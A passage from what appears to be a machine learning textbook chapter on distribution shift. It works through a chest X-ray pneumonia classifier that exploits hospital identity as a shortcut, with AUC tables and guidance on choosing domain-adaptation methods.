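A model can therefore use the hospital as a shortcut to the label. The table reports performance as the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia receives a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

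| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The 0.931 overstates how well the model recognises pneumonia, because ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the images, gives 0.861. Within either hospital, the model trained on both scores much lower. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore does not show that the model recognises pneumonia less well there. To predict performance in Indiana, NIH is the better hospital to leave out of training, because its label frequency is close to Indiana's. The model trained on Mount Sinai alone scores 0.717 at NIH, fairly close to its 0.756 in Indiana.

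Zech and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by sampling 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH and varying the share with pneumonia. When the share was 5 per cent at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the share was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the combined data and 0.641 in Indiana.

Unlabelled images from Indiana would add little. A network recognised 96 per cent of them as coming from Indiana, so a test for input shift would certainly detect one, whether or not it did any harm. An estimate of label frequency from the model's outputs would mix the effects of scanners and patients with those of disease.

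Labels are more useful, but a random sample of 100 images would contain about one case of pneumonia. Even all 3,807 Indiana images include only 39 cases, so the AUC could be between 0.745 and 0.885. Those images still show that the model would be of little use for screening, because at a threshold that catches 38 of the 39 cases, it also flags 77 per cent of patients without pneumonia. With a sample of 150 known cases, one could estimate the share the model detects to within about 6 percentage points if that share is 80 per cent.

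DANN is unsuitable because matching features across hospitals with label frequencies of 34.2 and 1.2 per cent forces a combined error of at least 33 percentage points. Matching features within each class (class-conditional alignment) fits the direction of causation, since pneumonia changes the image, but it requires both hospitals to use the same definition of pneumonia. The first steps are therefore to relabel images from both hospitals under Indiana's definition and sample equal shares of pneumonia from each. Class-conditional alignment would then have to outperform ERM trained on the corrected data when both are tested on a hospital left out of training.

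### From findings to choices

| Finding | Choice | Condition to check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are concentrated on inputs that are rare in training, or refitting the last layer does not help | ERM with more varied data | The new data include those inputs |
| Label frequencies differ, but each class looks the same in every domain | Class-conditional alignment, with a threshold adjusted to the target | All domains use the same labelling rule |
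| Some features have a stable relation to the label, and the expected change affects the others | Invariant prediction | The training domains expose the unstable features, and the stable ones predict well enough |
| The same input has different labels in different domains, and the domain is known at deployment | Domain information as an extra input | Training includes domains similar to the target |
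| The relation between features and label has changed in the target, or unlabelled data fit several explanations | Target labels | The labelled cases are a random sample, or their selection is known |
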